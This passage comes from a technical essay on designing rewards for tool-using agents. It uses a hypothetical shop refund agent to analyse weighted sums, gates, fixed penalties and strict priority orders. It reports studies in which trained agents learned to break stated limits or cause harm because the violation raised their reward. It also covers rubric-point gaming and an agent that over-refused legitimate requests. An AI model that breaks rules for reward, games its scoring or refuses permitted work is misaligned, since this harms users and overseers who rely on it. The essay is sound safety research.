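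With ProRubric, the 4B model scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, both better than with the weighted sum. The 8B model scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 with the weighted sum. Both models' appropriateness was still well below its level before training, which was 54.1 for the 4B model and 62.5 for the 8B. The researchers attribute this to the fact that ProRubric still sums scores across groups, which rewards the model for adding material. The 4B model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, three times their original length.

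One of their examples shows how much a model could still trade. A patient reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the answer is graded on 32 criteria in four groups. The group on recognising an emergency has a weight of 59, and the other three have weights of 118, 36 and 20. An answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three scores 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

For the refund agent, the result depends on which checks share a group with the serious rule. Suppose the shop puts that rule (weight 5) in one group with the six checks that assume a refund, and the other 14 checks in a second group. An agent that pays the kettle customer fails the first group because it broke the serious rule, and an agent that refuses fails it because it recorded no reason code and sent no receipt. Both therefore get the same reward, 14/25, or 0.56. If the shop instead groups the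 serious rule with the 14 checks that a refusal can pass, refusing scores 19/25, or 0.76, and paying scores 6/25, or 0.24. Most people writing such a policy would naturally group checks by topic, which gives the worse of these two results.

Partial credit does not seem to be the problem in itself, because appropriateness was about the same (36.3) when ProRubric's judge marked each group of criteria from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail. None of the variants that did better than the weighted sum scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. Merging all the criteria into one group gave an appropriateness of 36.9, but coverage was lower, and in about two thirds of GRPO's groups of answers, every answer got the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. Adding the extra criterion about scope and suitability raised appropriateness to 43.1 with ProRubric and to 44.1 with the single overall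 mark.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to agents, because the model gave single written answers and called no tools. Nothing it wrote took effect until a person acted on it. Language models also scored the answers on both measures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as often as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure that balances the two kinds of error), but it did clearly worse than physicians on criteria about complex responses. The effect was also not universal, since on a separate set of general criteria the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

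### Easy criteria fill up first

If fixed weights reward easy and hard criteria equally, a model should learn to satisfy the easy ones and not the hard ones. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in three Qwen models. They called a criterion hard if the untrained model averaged below 5 out of 10 on it and easy if it averaged above 8.5. After Qwen3-8B was trained on general questions with fixed weights, its answers passed 88% of the easy criteria but only 36% of the hard ones.

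The hard criteria nevertheless improved the most, from an average score of 2.87 to 4.82, while the easy ones rose from 9.31 to 9.45. The model neglected hard criteria only in the sense that their scores remained much lower, and it did not sacrifice them to improve on easy ones. The study is evidence of slow progress on difficult requirements, which is a milder problem than the trade.

Their remedy is to adjust the weights during training. For each criterion, they estimate how fully the better answers in each group already satisfy it, as a number *P* between 0 and 1. They multiply the criterion's weight by $(1 - P + \epsilon)^{\gamma}$, where ε is a small constant and γ is 2, then rescale all the weights to keep their total the same. The share of hard criteria passed rose from 36% to 43%, with almost no loss on the easy ones.

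For a compliance score, this weighting has the same drawback as the similar one in *CompoWorld*, because a serious rule loses weight when the agent usually follows it. Suppose the refund agent verifies identity in 95% of attempts and sends a receipt in half of them. Ignoring ε, the serious rule's weight shrinks from 5 to 5 × 0.05², or 0.0125, and the receipt's from 1 to 0.25. A missing receipt would then carry 20 times the penalty of an unverified refund. If violations become common, *P* falls and the weight recovers, but by then the shop has had more of the unverified refunds it wants to keep rare.

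Raising the weight on one part of a score also does not reliably improve that part. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to draw business-process diagrams and scored the diagrams on syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. They compared 48 set-ups. Equal weights did better than weights that favoured one kind of quality, and the extra weight did not improve the quality it targeted. In some cases the model ended up producing a narrow range of poor diagrams. The study tested diagrams rather than refunds, but its result is a reason to measure compliance with the serious rule separately after raising that rule's weight.

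### An agent trained on a compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez ran the experiment closest to the refund agent. They used a graded score for following procedural rules as the reward for an agent with tools. In their artificial tasks, the agent receives a written procedure, such as processing every item in a list and then combining the results, and its tools do integer arithmetic under names like "tool_a". A program runs each procedure correctly, records the calls, and derives six layers of rules from that record.

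| Layer | What the rules test | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| 2 | Arguments given in the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
| 3 | The whole sequence of calls is in order | 4.0 |
| 4 | Particular pairs of calls are in order | 3.0 |
| 5 | Each tool runs the right number of times, and forbidden tools never run | 3.0 |
| 6 | All arguments are exact, including computed values | 1.0 |

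Layers 3 to 5, which cover order and counts, hold about 73% of the total weight. The weights reflect the structure of the procedure, not the harm a violation would cause. An extra call to a forbidden tool can break a branching rule and a count rule, worth 5.0 together, while two calls in the wrong order can break a sequence rule and a pair rule, worth 7.0. This weighting is reasonable when every tool does arithmetic, but few people would accept it if the forbidden tool sent money to strangers.

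The compliance score made up half of the reward:

$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,A + 0.25\,e^{-d}$$

Here *C* is the compliance score, and *A* is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The last term measures closeness to the recorded correct run. The distance *d* grows by 1 for each missing, extra or wrong tool call and by 0.5 for a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments.

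They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 300 short tasks, sampling 16 attempts at each. Compliance and accuracy improved together on every test set.

| Test tasks | Number | Compliance before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new numbers | 83 | 0.564 to 0.850 | 4.8% to 67.5% |
| Familiar procedures, some with extra calls | 100 | 0.619 to 0.769 | 12.0% to 46.0% |
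| Procedures left out of training | 39 | 0.628 to 0.803 | 7.7% to 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 39 | 0.647 to 0.772 | 23.1% to 61.5% |
| Full benchmark, longer tasks | 360 | 0.562 to 0.775 | 13.4% to 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the agent also went from about 50 tool calls per task to 9. Its gains on unfamiliar procedures and tool names suggest that it learned something general about following instructions in order. This is good evidence that a graded compliance score can teach an agent to follow procedures. Anyone who objects to such scores has to account for this result, since an all-or-nothing reward would have given this model little to learn from at the start.

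However, the experiment gave the agent little reason to make the trade. Each task came with a run that kept every rule and earned full marks for the answer and for closeness, so the trade could persist only if the agent could not reliably produce that run. No task forced it to choose between rules, as the kettle customer does. Elkoussy and Perez argue that because all three parts of the reward rose together, the agent was not cheating by satisfying the rules with nearly empty runs. That argument is sound, but it does not address trades between rules.

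Elkoussy and Perez's figures could not show such a trade even if it had happened. They report how often seven untrained models passed each layer, but for the trained model they give only overall averages and results by type of procedure. An average can rise while compliance with the most important rule falls. Suppose the refund agent always verifies identity before training and passes an average of 9.05 of the 20 procedural checks, for a mean score of 14.05/25, or 0.562. After training, it never verifies identity but passes an average of 19.375 procedural checks, for a mean score of 19.375/25, or 0.775. These match the averages that Elkoussy and Perez report for the full benchmark, yet in this invented case the rate of unverified refunds has risen from zero to 100%. Nothing suggests that this happened in their experiment, but the average alone does not rule it out.

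Improvement was uneven across procedures, and compliance fell on three of the 17 types tested. On one of these, which filters items and then processes them, compliance fell from 0.707 to 0.505, while correct answers rose from none to one in 18. On another, with nested loops, compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560 and correct answers fell from six in seven to one in seven. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model had satisfied the loop rules with short runs that skipped most of the work, while the trained model attempted the whole procedure and failed. The samples are too small to support many further conclusions.

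### Agents that learned to break a serious rule

Two experiments from November 2026 counted violations separately from reward, and in both, training made violations more common. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which the agent could always finish the work within the rules but could get more reward by breaking them. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs using its own machine and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but the software does not enforce it, and the reward measures only how much useful work the agent does.

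After GRPO training, the agent (Qwen3.5-4B) broke the limit in 75.0% of attempts, up from 27.1% before training. The amount of real work rose from 0.675 to 0.908 out of 1, so an evaluator who checked only the quality of the work would have recorded a clear success. The share of attempts that finished the job without any violation fell from 72.9% to 25.0%.

The agent learned this even when most tasks contained no conflict. Shen mixed tasks that offered a profitable violation with ordinary ones, so that they made up a quarter of the training. At first this helped, with profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% when every task offered one. After 128 updates, however, the figure with the mixed training had reached 97.9%. A shop's agent could therefore learn to break the rules even if most customers can prove who they are.

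The reward in these runs gave the rule no weight (*W* was zero, in the terms of the refund agent), so any gain from breaking it raised the reward. When Shen subtracted a fixed penalty of 1 from every attempt that contained a violation, the violation rate dropped to 8.3%, below the untrained model's. The experiment therefore shows that agents find and learn to commit violations that raise their reward, but not that they would do so when a graded score already deducts something for the breach.

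Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, did deduct a little reward each time the agent checked before acting, and they penalized severe harm. They studied harmless requests with a hidden danger, such as a cleanup task in which some of the files are still in use. The agent can check first or act at once, which is usually fine but occasionally causes severe harm. Their main benchmark has 1,295 such tasks from 64 areas of business, and the danger is present in about 12% of attempts.

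GRPO training made each of three open models more harmful on both this benchmark and a second one. On the second benchmark, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of the dangerous attempts before training and 86.3% after it. A tenth of the attempts there were dangerous, so the overall harm rate rose from about 3% to 9%. The share of safe tasks the agent completed also rose, from 64.8% to 85.9%. A test on the retail tasks of *τ-bench*, where a customer may withdraw a request at the moment of confirmation, showed the same pattern.

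The refund agent runs the same risk when it prepares a draft payment for an unverified customer. If checking lowers the score by one point and always prevents the harm, a 10% chance of harm makes checking worthwhile only if the penalty for harm is more than ten points. Dong and colleagues found that acting at once earned more on average than checking, and the agents had learned to do so.

They also tried penalties 4 and 8 times as large. Even at 8 times, harm on the main benchmark stayed above the untrained level for all three models (94.3% of dangerous attempts for Qwen3-8B, compared with 91.6% before training), partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which cancels much of the increase. Their reward combines task success, effort and harm, not a list of procedural rules with a weight for each.

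### How much of the evidence is direct?

A direct test would train an agent on a severity-weighted operating policy and report serious violations separately from the score. A search for such a study from 2026 found none. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) comes close because it uses a program to check each of the agent's tool calls against a policy. It defines a reward that subtracts a fixed amount for every forbidden call, but its training uses only the verdict on the whole attempt. For one of its methods, an attempt counts as a good example if it completes the task with no forbidden calls. An agent trained this way gets no partial credit, so it cannot trade a forbidden call for credit elsewhere. RuBAS, a 2026 method that trains agents for safety on checklists, may also be relevant, though Dong and colleagues group it with work in which the input itself reveals the harm.

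| Study | Agent with tools? | Reward | Serious violations counted separately? | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | No | Weighted sum of criteria | In part, through physicians' criteria | Score rose, appropriateness fell |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Yes | Half of it a weighted compliance score | No, the tasks have no serious rule | Compliance and accuracy rose |
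| Shen | Yes | Useful work only | Yes | Work and violations rose |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | Success, effort and a penalty for harm | Yes | Completion and harm rose |

The direct evidence therefore comes from a single experiment with one small model and arithmetic tools. Its results on procedure are encouraging, but it provides no evidence about serious violations. The other evidence is only analogous. The medical experiment used a weighted sum but had no agent. Shen and Dong and colleagues studied agents and real violations, but without a long list of minor rules whose points could make up for a violation.

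The analogies are still quite useful because they support separate steps of the argument. The edited medical answers show that checklist points can make up for a missing piece of critical advice. Agents can learn a violation that raises their reward, even when the instructions forbid it and most tasks offer no such gain. A penalty for harm does not stop them if taking the risk still earns more reward on average. If a compliance score rewarded an unverified refund more than a refusal, enough training would very likely produce unverified refunds. It is unknown how often real operating policies create that situation, or how much training it would take when the score already deducts several points for the breach.

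## Do gates and large fixed penalties remove the trade?

Under the weighted sum, the refund agent scores 0.80 for paying the kettle customer and 0.76 for refusing. A designer can change how the rules combine, rather than adjust the weights, so that a serious violation cancels the rest of the score or subtracts far more points than following procedure can add. These schemes score the refusal higher, and in several training experiments they worked better than summing the scores. But they still let an agent accept a small risk of a serious violation in return for a few more procedural points, and many give it no reason to limit the damage after a violation.

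### Four ways to combine the rules

*C* is the compliance score, *m* is the share of procedural checks passed, and *s* is 1 if the agent kept the serious rule and 0 if it broke it. The table compares the weighted sum with four alternatives. Its last column covers the earlier draft refund example, in which the draft passes one more procedural check than a refusal but may cause the payment system to send the money too early.

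| Reward | Formula | Refuse | Pay | Draft pays if risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $C$ | 0.76 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Gate | $sC$ | 0.76 | 0 | 5% |
| Product | $s \times m$ | 0.70 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Minimum | $\min(s, m)$ | 0.70 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | $C - 10(1 - s)$ | 0.76 | −9.20 | 0.4% |

The gate requires the least. The shop must name the serious rule in advance, and a refusal must be able to score above 0. If the shop also put a gate on sending a receipt, refusing would score 0 too, and the agent would have no reason to prefer it to breaking the serious rule.

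The product works here only because it pools the 20 procedural checks into one share. If the shop multiplied all 21 rules as ones and zeros, the refusal would also score 0, because it fails six of them. The shop could instead give every failure a factor above zero, such as 0.95 for a procedural check and 0.1 for the serious rule. Refusing then scores 0.74 and paying scores 0.10. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, so procedural failures can again be traded against the serious one. Failing 45 checks lowers the score slightly more than one unverified refund does, and a long enough policy could contain that many.

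*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests agents that search company records. It multiplies an agent's score by $(1 - v)^2$, where *v* is the number of violations divided by the total number of tool calls. A violation rate of 25% leaves 56% of the score, and a rate of 50% leaves 25%. If the refund agent makes 20 calls and one is the forbidden payment, its score drops from 0.80 to 0.72, and refusing scores higher. If it makes 40 calls, the same payment leaves it just above 0.76, and paying scores higher again. An agent trained on this score could therefore reduce the penalty for a violation by adding harmless lookups. Flynt built the score only for evaluation and reports the violation rate separately, so readers can see the problem.

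Taking the minimum works only with the same pooling as the product and a serious rule that is pass or fail. If the shop graded that rule by the amount at stake and gave a £30 unverified refund 0.75, paying the refund would score 0.75, more than the 0.70 for refusing it. The minimum also rewards improvement only in the worst part of an attempt, which can slow learning when several parts are weak.

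A fixed penalty has to exceed 0.04 to put refusing ahead of paying. To rank every attempt that keeps the serious rule above every attempt that breaks it, the penalty has to exceed 0.60, because the worst attempt that keeps the rule scores 0.20 and the best attempt that breaks it scores 0.80. A fixed penalty acts as a heavier weight on the serious rule. Since each procedural check is worth 0.04, a penalty of 10 raises the exchange rate from 5 procedural checks per serious rule to 255. Its one advantage over a heavier weight is that it is applied outside the score, so the procedural checks keep their weights.

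### Risk

A gate sounds absolute, but it takes away only what the attempt would have earned. For the draft that is 0.80, the value of 20 procedural checks. If the payment goes out early with probability *p*, the draft has the higher expected reward when

$$(1 - p) \times 0.80 > 0.76$$

so whenever *p* is below 5%. A weight of 25 on the serious rule accepts the draft only below 4%, which makes the gate slightly more permissive than the heavier weight it is supposed to improve on.

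Under a gate, the risky route has the higher expected reward whenever its risk of a violation is below $1 - r_{safe}/r_{risky}$, where $r_{safe}$ and $r_{risky}$ are what each route earns if nothing goes wrong. This threshold rises as the safe route gets worse. If refusing earned only 0.40, a draft that earned 0.80 would have the higher expected reward at any risk below 50%. So no procedural record can make up for an unverified refund that has happened, but a slightly better record can still make up for a chance of one.

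With the penalty of 10, a draft that goes wrong scores 0.60 − 10, so drafting is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.4%. A gate can give a similar result if it sets the reward to −10 instead of 0. Both methods work by lowering the score for the bad outcome, and the designer still has to choose the number.

*TEMPO* (2026) argues that a gate on whole groups of attempts avoids this choice. The paper trains models to forecast past events without leaking information from after the date in question. Because a model can offset any finite penalty per leak with better forecasts, *TEMPO* rewards forecasting only when none of the *G* attempts in a group leaks. If each attempt leaks with probability *q*, the group qualifies with probability $(1 - q)^G$, which shrinks quickly as *G* grows, and the paper concludes that no finite gain in performance can compensate for leaking.

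That conclusion is exact only for infinitely large groups. Suppose the shop uses groups of eight and a group with any violation earns nothing. Training then favors the draft when $(1 - p)^8 \times 0.80$ exceeds 0.76, which happens below a risk of about 0.6%. This limit is much stricter than 5%, but it still allows some risk of a violation in exchange for a higher score. The rule also weakens learning, since at a risk of 3% per attempt about 22% of groups would earn nothing for their other qualities.

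### A penalty of 10 in a financial assistant

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained and deployed an agent with a fixed penalty of 10. The agent helps investment advisers look up clients' portfolios, funds and market data, and it must not guarantee returns or recommend individual stocks. The model, Qwen3-14B, first imitated 4,200 example trajectories. It then trained with GRPO, and finally it learned from pairs of answers that compliance officers had ranked. The GRPO reward has four terms:

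$$R = R_{format} + R_{correct} + R_{efficient} + R_{comply}$$

The format term is 1 if the output is well formed and 0 otherwise. Correctness is the product of three numbers: 1 if every tool the agent named exists and 0 otherwise, the share of the required tools it called, and the accuracy of the parameters it passed. Efficiency starts at 1 and falls with each step beyond the shortest annotated solution, to a minimum of 0. The compliance term is −10 if the checker finds a violation and 0 otherwise.

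The first three terms add up to at most 3, so with a penalty of 10, a perfect answer that breaks a rule scores −7, while no compliant answer scores below 0. Any penalty above 3 would rank every compliant answer above every violation, but this was evidently not enough, since Liu reports that a penalty of 5 was too small and that 20 worked no better than 10. The reason may be that a smaller penalty leaves more room for risky habits. With a penalty of 5, a habit that earns an extra 0.5 elsewhere raises the average reward if it causes a violation less than 10% of the time. With a penalty of 10, that limit falls to 5%. This is a guess, because Liu gives no results for the other two settings, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group also changes how strongly a penalty affects training.

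Multiplying the three parts of correctness did remove a different trade. When Liu added them instead, the model learned to make up for the wrong tool with good parameters. The tool-error rate after GRPO rose from 15% to 22%, and the share of completed tasks fell from 88% to 80%. This is fairly direct evidence that adding scores teaches an agent to offset one failure with another success, and that multiplying them discourages this. However, the evidence concerns tool-use errors, not breaches of the rules on financial advice.

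For those breaches, the results on a private test of 500 real queries are as follows.

| System | Penalty of 10 in the reward? | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system built from several models | No | 12.0% |
| Imitation only | No | 10.5% |
| PPO (an older training method), success-or-failure reward | No | 8.0% |
| GRPO, success-or-failure reward | No | 6.5% |
| GRPO, four-term reward with correctness added up | Yes | 6.2% |
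| Full ToolRLA, with the product and the preference stage | Yes | 0.8% |

The violation rate fell by 11.2 points. GRPO without any penalty accounts for 5.5 of those points. The version with the penalty did only 0.3 points better, a difference of one or two answers out of 500, and its reward also differed in other ways. The last 5.4 points came with two simultaneous changes, the product and the preference stage. Liu credits the preference stage, which is plausible because the product scores the agent's use of tools, not what it tells advisers. Liu also reports that violations became more common in a separate test without the penalty, but gives no figure. The penalty's own share of the reduction is therefore unknown, and the part these comparisons show is small.

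In one case that the penalty missed, an adviser asked whether a client's account showed any large recent redemptions. After GRPO, the agent reported a redemption of $500,000, then speculated that the client might be losing confidence in the market and suggested monitoring her emotional state. The answer passed the checker because it contained no guaranteed return or stock recommendation, but compliance officers would have rejected it. A larger penalty would not have helped, since the checker never applied it to this answer. After the preference stage, the agent reported only the redemption.

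The preference stage also led the agent to over-refuse. After training on 2,038 pairs from the officers' rankings, it at first refused 8% of the time when it should have helped. Liu then added about 300 pairs that favored a helpful answer over an overcautious one, and also kept the model closer to its earlier version. Over-refusal fell to 1.5%.

More than 80 advisers used the agent over three months. They had to retry 9% of queries, down from 28% with the earlier system, and abandoned 14%, down from 35%. Handling a consultation took 7 minutes instead of 12, satisfaction rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and daily use grew from about 800 queries to over 1,200. The paper's summary also lists the fall in violations from 12% to 0.8% as a deployment result. But those figures appear in the table for the private test, and the deployment table has no violation rate, so it is unclear how often the agent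 broke the rules with real advisers.

### Gates compared with sums

Other experiments compare a gate with a sum more directly, though none uses an operating policy like the shop's. The simplest is in mathematics, where *H$^2$R* (2026) gives a model credit for its intermediate steps. With a hard gate, a correct answer earns between 0.6 and 1 depending on those steps, and a wrong answer earns 0. The 7B model reached 45.65% accuracy with this gate, 41.30% with a softer one and 39.13% with none. Wrong answers that still collected at least three points for their steps made up 0% of responses with the hard gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 34.2% with no gate.

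A gate helps less when cheating gains little. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a test of whether code works with a score from a second model, which learns to tell solutions by the model being trained from human ones. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them made little difference for bug fixing, but a large difference on a coding puzzle where cheating was easy to learn and to detect. Multiplying removed the reward that detected cheating still earned when the scores were added.

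Based on similar experience, *What Broke & Why* recommends that when a model exploits a reward with several parts, developers put the lesser parts behind a gate instead of adjusting their weights. It also warns that a gate that almost never opens teaches the model nothing. If the refund agent began by verifying only 10% of customers, all four attempts in a group would skip verification about 66% of the time and all score 0. The guide suggests first training on examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. A shop could also wait until the agent usually verifies customers before adding the gate.

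*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared a gate with a merged score, using the same criteria in both. Its main reward measures the probability the model assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. A model also wrote a few essential yes-or-no criteria for each task. In the merged version, half the reward came from these criteria and half from the main reward. In the gated version, the criteria only determined whether a group of attempts could be used for training. The scores below are win rates against the untrained model, so 50 means no change.

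| Reward | Revising scientific paragraphs | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria only | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| Main reward only | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Both, added together | 54.6 | 52.1 |
| Main reward, criteria as a gate | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| The same, with uninformative tasks removed | 63.7 | 57.6 |

Adding the two rewards together did worse than using either alone. On the paragraphs, the model trained on the sum also stopped revising, because an unchanged paragraph could still score well on the main reward. The gate discarded groups in which every attempt failed an essential criterion. The paper compares 54.6 with 63.7, but that difference includes the effect of removing uninformative tasks. Without that removal, the gate still leads by 7 points on the paragraphs and 4 on medicine. The model trained with the gate also learned to meet the criteria, although meeting them never added to its reward.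 On new paragraph tasks, the share it met rose from 46.2% to 81.4%.

This gate would still let the refund agent make the trade. It requires that at least one attempt in the group meet each criterion, and that the top quarter of attempts by reward each meet at least 60% of the criteria. If one attempt refuses the kettle customer and the others pay, the attempts together meet all 21 rules, and each one that pays still meets 20, or 95%. The group therefore passes, and training can reinforce the forbidden refund. The experiment supports keeping essential criteria out of a sum, but a serious rule needs its own gate.

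Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use such a gate on individual answers. During training, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the model has exploited a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds one that forbids the trick. One user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the model returned Python code because the checklist asked only for a script. The reward is

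$$r_{veto} = r \prod_j s_j$$

where *r* is the share of all criteria met and $s_j$ is 0 if the answer breaks the *j*-th rule against tricks. Breaking any of these rules makes the reward 0.

When Li and colleagues replaced the veto with a weighted average, the model scored lower on all eight measures they report for the comparison. The differences were modest, such as 80.8 against 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, and 3.4 against 5.3 on a harder test of general chat. They explain that averaging let the model make up for a trick by meeting other criteria.

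They also warn that a veto magnifies the effect of a badly written rule, and one of their tests supports the warning. Without the reference answers, other strong models agreed with the judge's decisions about tricks only 65.3% of the time, down from 95.2%. The InfoBench score dropped to 77.4, below the 81.2 reached by ordinary checklist training without a veto. If the shop's checker wrongly treated customers verified by phone as unverified, a weighted sum would take 0.20 off the score for a good refund, while a gate would remove the whole score. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on images, limits one source of such mistakes. A confirmed serious error removes all credit for the answer, but an unreadable output from the checker does not.

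Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria for questions about images into essential and additional ones. The reward is a weighted sum, but it becomes 0 if the answer scores below half on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. In the kettle case, marking only the serious rule as essential gives 0.76 for refusing and 0 for paying. The method raised average results on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. Yu and colleagues' ablations concern the accuracy of the checker and none removes the gate, so it is unclear how much of the gain the gate produced.

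### Removing a reward without paying for compliance

A veto can also be one-sided: it removes credit for a violation but pays nothing for avoiding one. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, train image generators on a prediction of which images people will like, together with checks on how well each image matches the request. After a first round of training, the model had begun to add garbled text and to turn requested illustrations into photographs. They built detectors for both faults and changed the preference reward *z* to

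$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

where *v* is 1 if a detector finds a fault. A positive preference reward becomes 0, a negative one stays as it was, and the other rewards are untouched.

They compared this with an ordinary sum in which avoiding the faults earned its own reward. The model trained with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, and the one trained with the sum won 52.6%. With a different preference model, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. The same training with no detectors won 64.2% and 58.1%, so the veto did about as well as leaving the detectors out, and most of its lead over the sum comes from how badly the sum did. The results come from a single random seed. They are better evidence against rewarding an agent for avoiding a fault than for any overall gain from the veto, although the two models failed on different requests and the version with the veto rendered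 text more cleanly.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses the same idea for agents. Its reward partly depends on a language model's rating of whether the agent followed a good procedure, such as testing and fixing repeatedly, which an agent could fake by running the same test over and over. A program therefore gives each step −1 if it matches a known trick and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't build up credit by adding clean steps.

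The refund agent's reward could apply a one-sided veto to the six checks that assume a refund. If paying an unverified customer cancelled the credit for those checks, paying would score 14/25, or 0.56, and refusing would still score 0.76. The agent would no longer score higher by making the forbidden refund, and it would keep its credit for the rest of its work.

### After the gate has closed

Suppose the agent prepares a draft refund for the kettle customer and the payment system sends the money. With a zeroing gate, the reward is now 0 whatever the agent does next, so training doesn't favor alerting a human and trying to recall the payment over issuing a second refund and reading out the account holder's address.

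*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1970) describes this problem in criminal law and argues that punishment has to rise with the offence. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, someone who has committed assault risks no further punishment by killing. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal 5,000. Extra punishment for the worse crime provides what Stigler called marginal deterrence, and a single maximum penalty removes it.

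The argument is even stronger for a fixed penalty that applies only once. Under $C - 10(1 - s)$, each procedural check the agent passes still adds 0.04 to the reward after the first violation. If a second unverified refund let the agent pass one more check, making it would increase the reward. With a zeroing gate, the reward would at least stay at zero either way.

This objection matters more when the agent often commits a first violation. If the gate works and unverified refunds become very rare, a second one could occur in only a few training attempts. The objection is strongest early in training, when violations are common, and after accidents. A shop would care a great deal about what the agent does after an accident, and under a gate the agent has learned nothing about that from the reward.

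The shop could keep grading below the gate by giving the ordinary score when there is no serious violation and a reward of −*n* when there are *n* of them. Every violation, including the tenth, then lowers the reward by at least one full point, and any attempt without a serious violation still scores higher than any attempt with one. The accepted risk for the draft falls to 2.2%. The shop could also reward repair, for instance by giving −0.5 instead of −1 if the agent reports the mistake and recovers the money. However, the smaller penalty raises the accepted risk to 3.1% if the agent always manages the repair.

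The reward formula in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* starts with a task score of 0 or 1 and subtracts λ for each forbidden tool call. A designer who trained an agent on this reward would have to set λ above 1 so that completing a task with one forbidden call earned less than failing it with none.

*SiLR* (2026) gives some evidence that the grading should reflect how bad the violation is. It trains agents to bring a system back within its limits, with a gate screening their actions, and then tests them with the gate removed. Agents recovered the system at a rate of 0.844 when the reward measured how far each limit was exceeded, 0.733 when it used a few grades of verdict, and 0.667 when it counted violations. Only agents trained with the first reward did better than the untrained agent. On 15 new scenarios, they succeeded in 14, compared with 9 for the untrained agent. The test is small, but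 it suggests that counting unverified refunds may teach less than measuring the money lost.

Another reply is to end the attempt at the first serious violation, so that there is no second one to deter. This is easy to do in a simulated shop, but the agent then never practises what to do after a mistake, which is the situation the objection is about. And if the reward also includes a penalty for every further step, an agent in a hopeless conversation might break the rule to get out early, unless the penalty for the violation exceeds the total step penalties it would avoid.

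A shop can instead stop the forbidden call before it takes effect. Before each tool call, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) runs a short program that either allows the call or returns a message explaining why it is not allowed. The agent can then make a new plan. If the shop added this check to its refund tool, no money would leave the shop, the conversation would continue to a handover, and the agent would get practice at recovering from a bad decision.

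A gate changes what the reward has to do, but the reward still matters. If a blocked attempt carries no penalty, the agent may learn to try the refund every time and rely on the tool to block it. Once the gate was removed in *SiLR*, agents trained with the two weaker rewards did worse than untrained ones, which the paper takes as a sign that they had come to depend on the gate. The program in *Reason Less, Verify More* also lets a call through if the check itself crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work. If that happened, a refund agent that had learned to rely on the gate would pay the stranger.

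## What does a strict priority order guarantee, and what does it cost?

Under a gate or a fixed penalty, the refund agent could still gain by risking an unverified payment to satisfy one more procedural check. A strict priority order, or lexicographic order, rules that out. The designer ranks the objectives, and the agent considers the second only to choose among options that tie for best on the first, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The objectives are expected values, so a risk of harm counts even if no harm occurs.

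Suppose the shop's first priority is a low probability of an unverified refund, and its second is a high expected number of procedural passes. As before, *p* is the chance that the payment system sends the draft refund too early.

| Option for the kettle customer | Probability of an unverified refund | Procedural checks passed | Expected compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 14 | 0.76 |
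| Prepare a draft | *p* | 15 | 0.80 − 0.20*p* |
| Pay | 1 | 20 | 0.80 |

Refusing is best on the first objective, so the draft loses at any *p* above zero, however many extra checks it passes.

Another shop might rank the whole graded score first and task success second. Its agent still pays the kettle customer, because 0.80 is higher than 0.76. The order protects only what has its own tier, because within a tier the weighted sum still applies, with its exchange rate of 5. Two serious rules that share a tier can also be traded off against each other. If the top tier counted unverified refunds and leaked addresses together, the agent would make one unverified refund to prevent two leaks.

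A strict order causes problems even with honest customers. Suppose that when the agent refunds a properly verified customer, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the software pays before the check registers. Refusing carries no such chance, so a strict order makes the agent refuse everyone. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes an agent that minimises expected norm violations first and maximises reward last. The paper found this order inadequate when a fully compliant route to the goal also exists, and added a version that takes the most compliant route to a goal state whenever it can reach one. A shop using this version would have to count a handover as a goal state, or the agent would pay the kettle customer.

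### Why one number cannot express the order

Economists usually justify maximising a single number with four axioms about preferences between gambles. One of them, continuity, concerns any three prospects ranked best, middle and worst. It requires some mixture of the best and the worst to be exactly as good as the middle one. The break-even risks for the draft are mixtures of this kind. If a draft that goes well scores 0.80, a refusal scores 0.76 and an unverified refund scores *v*, the agent is indifferent between drafting and refusing when

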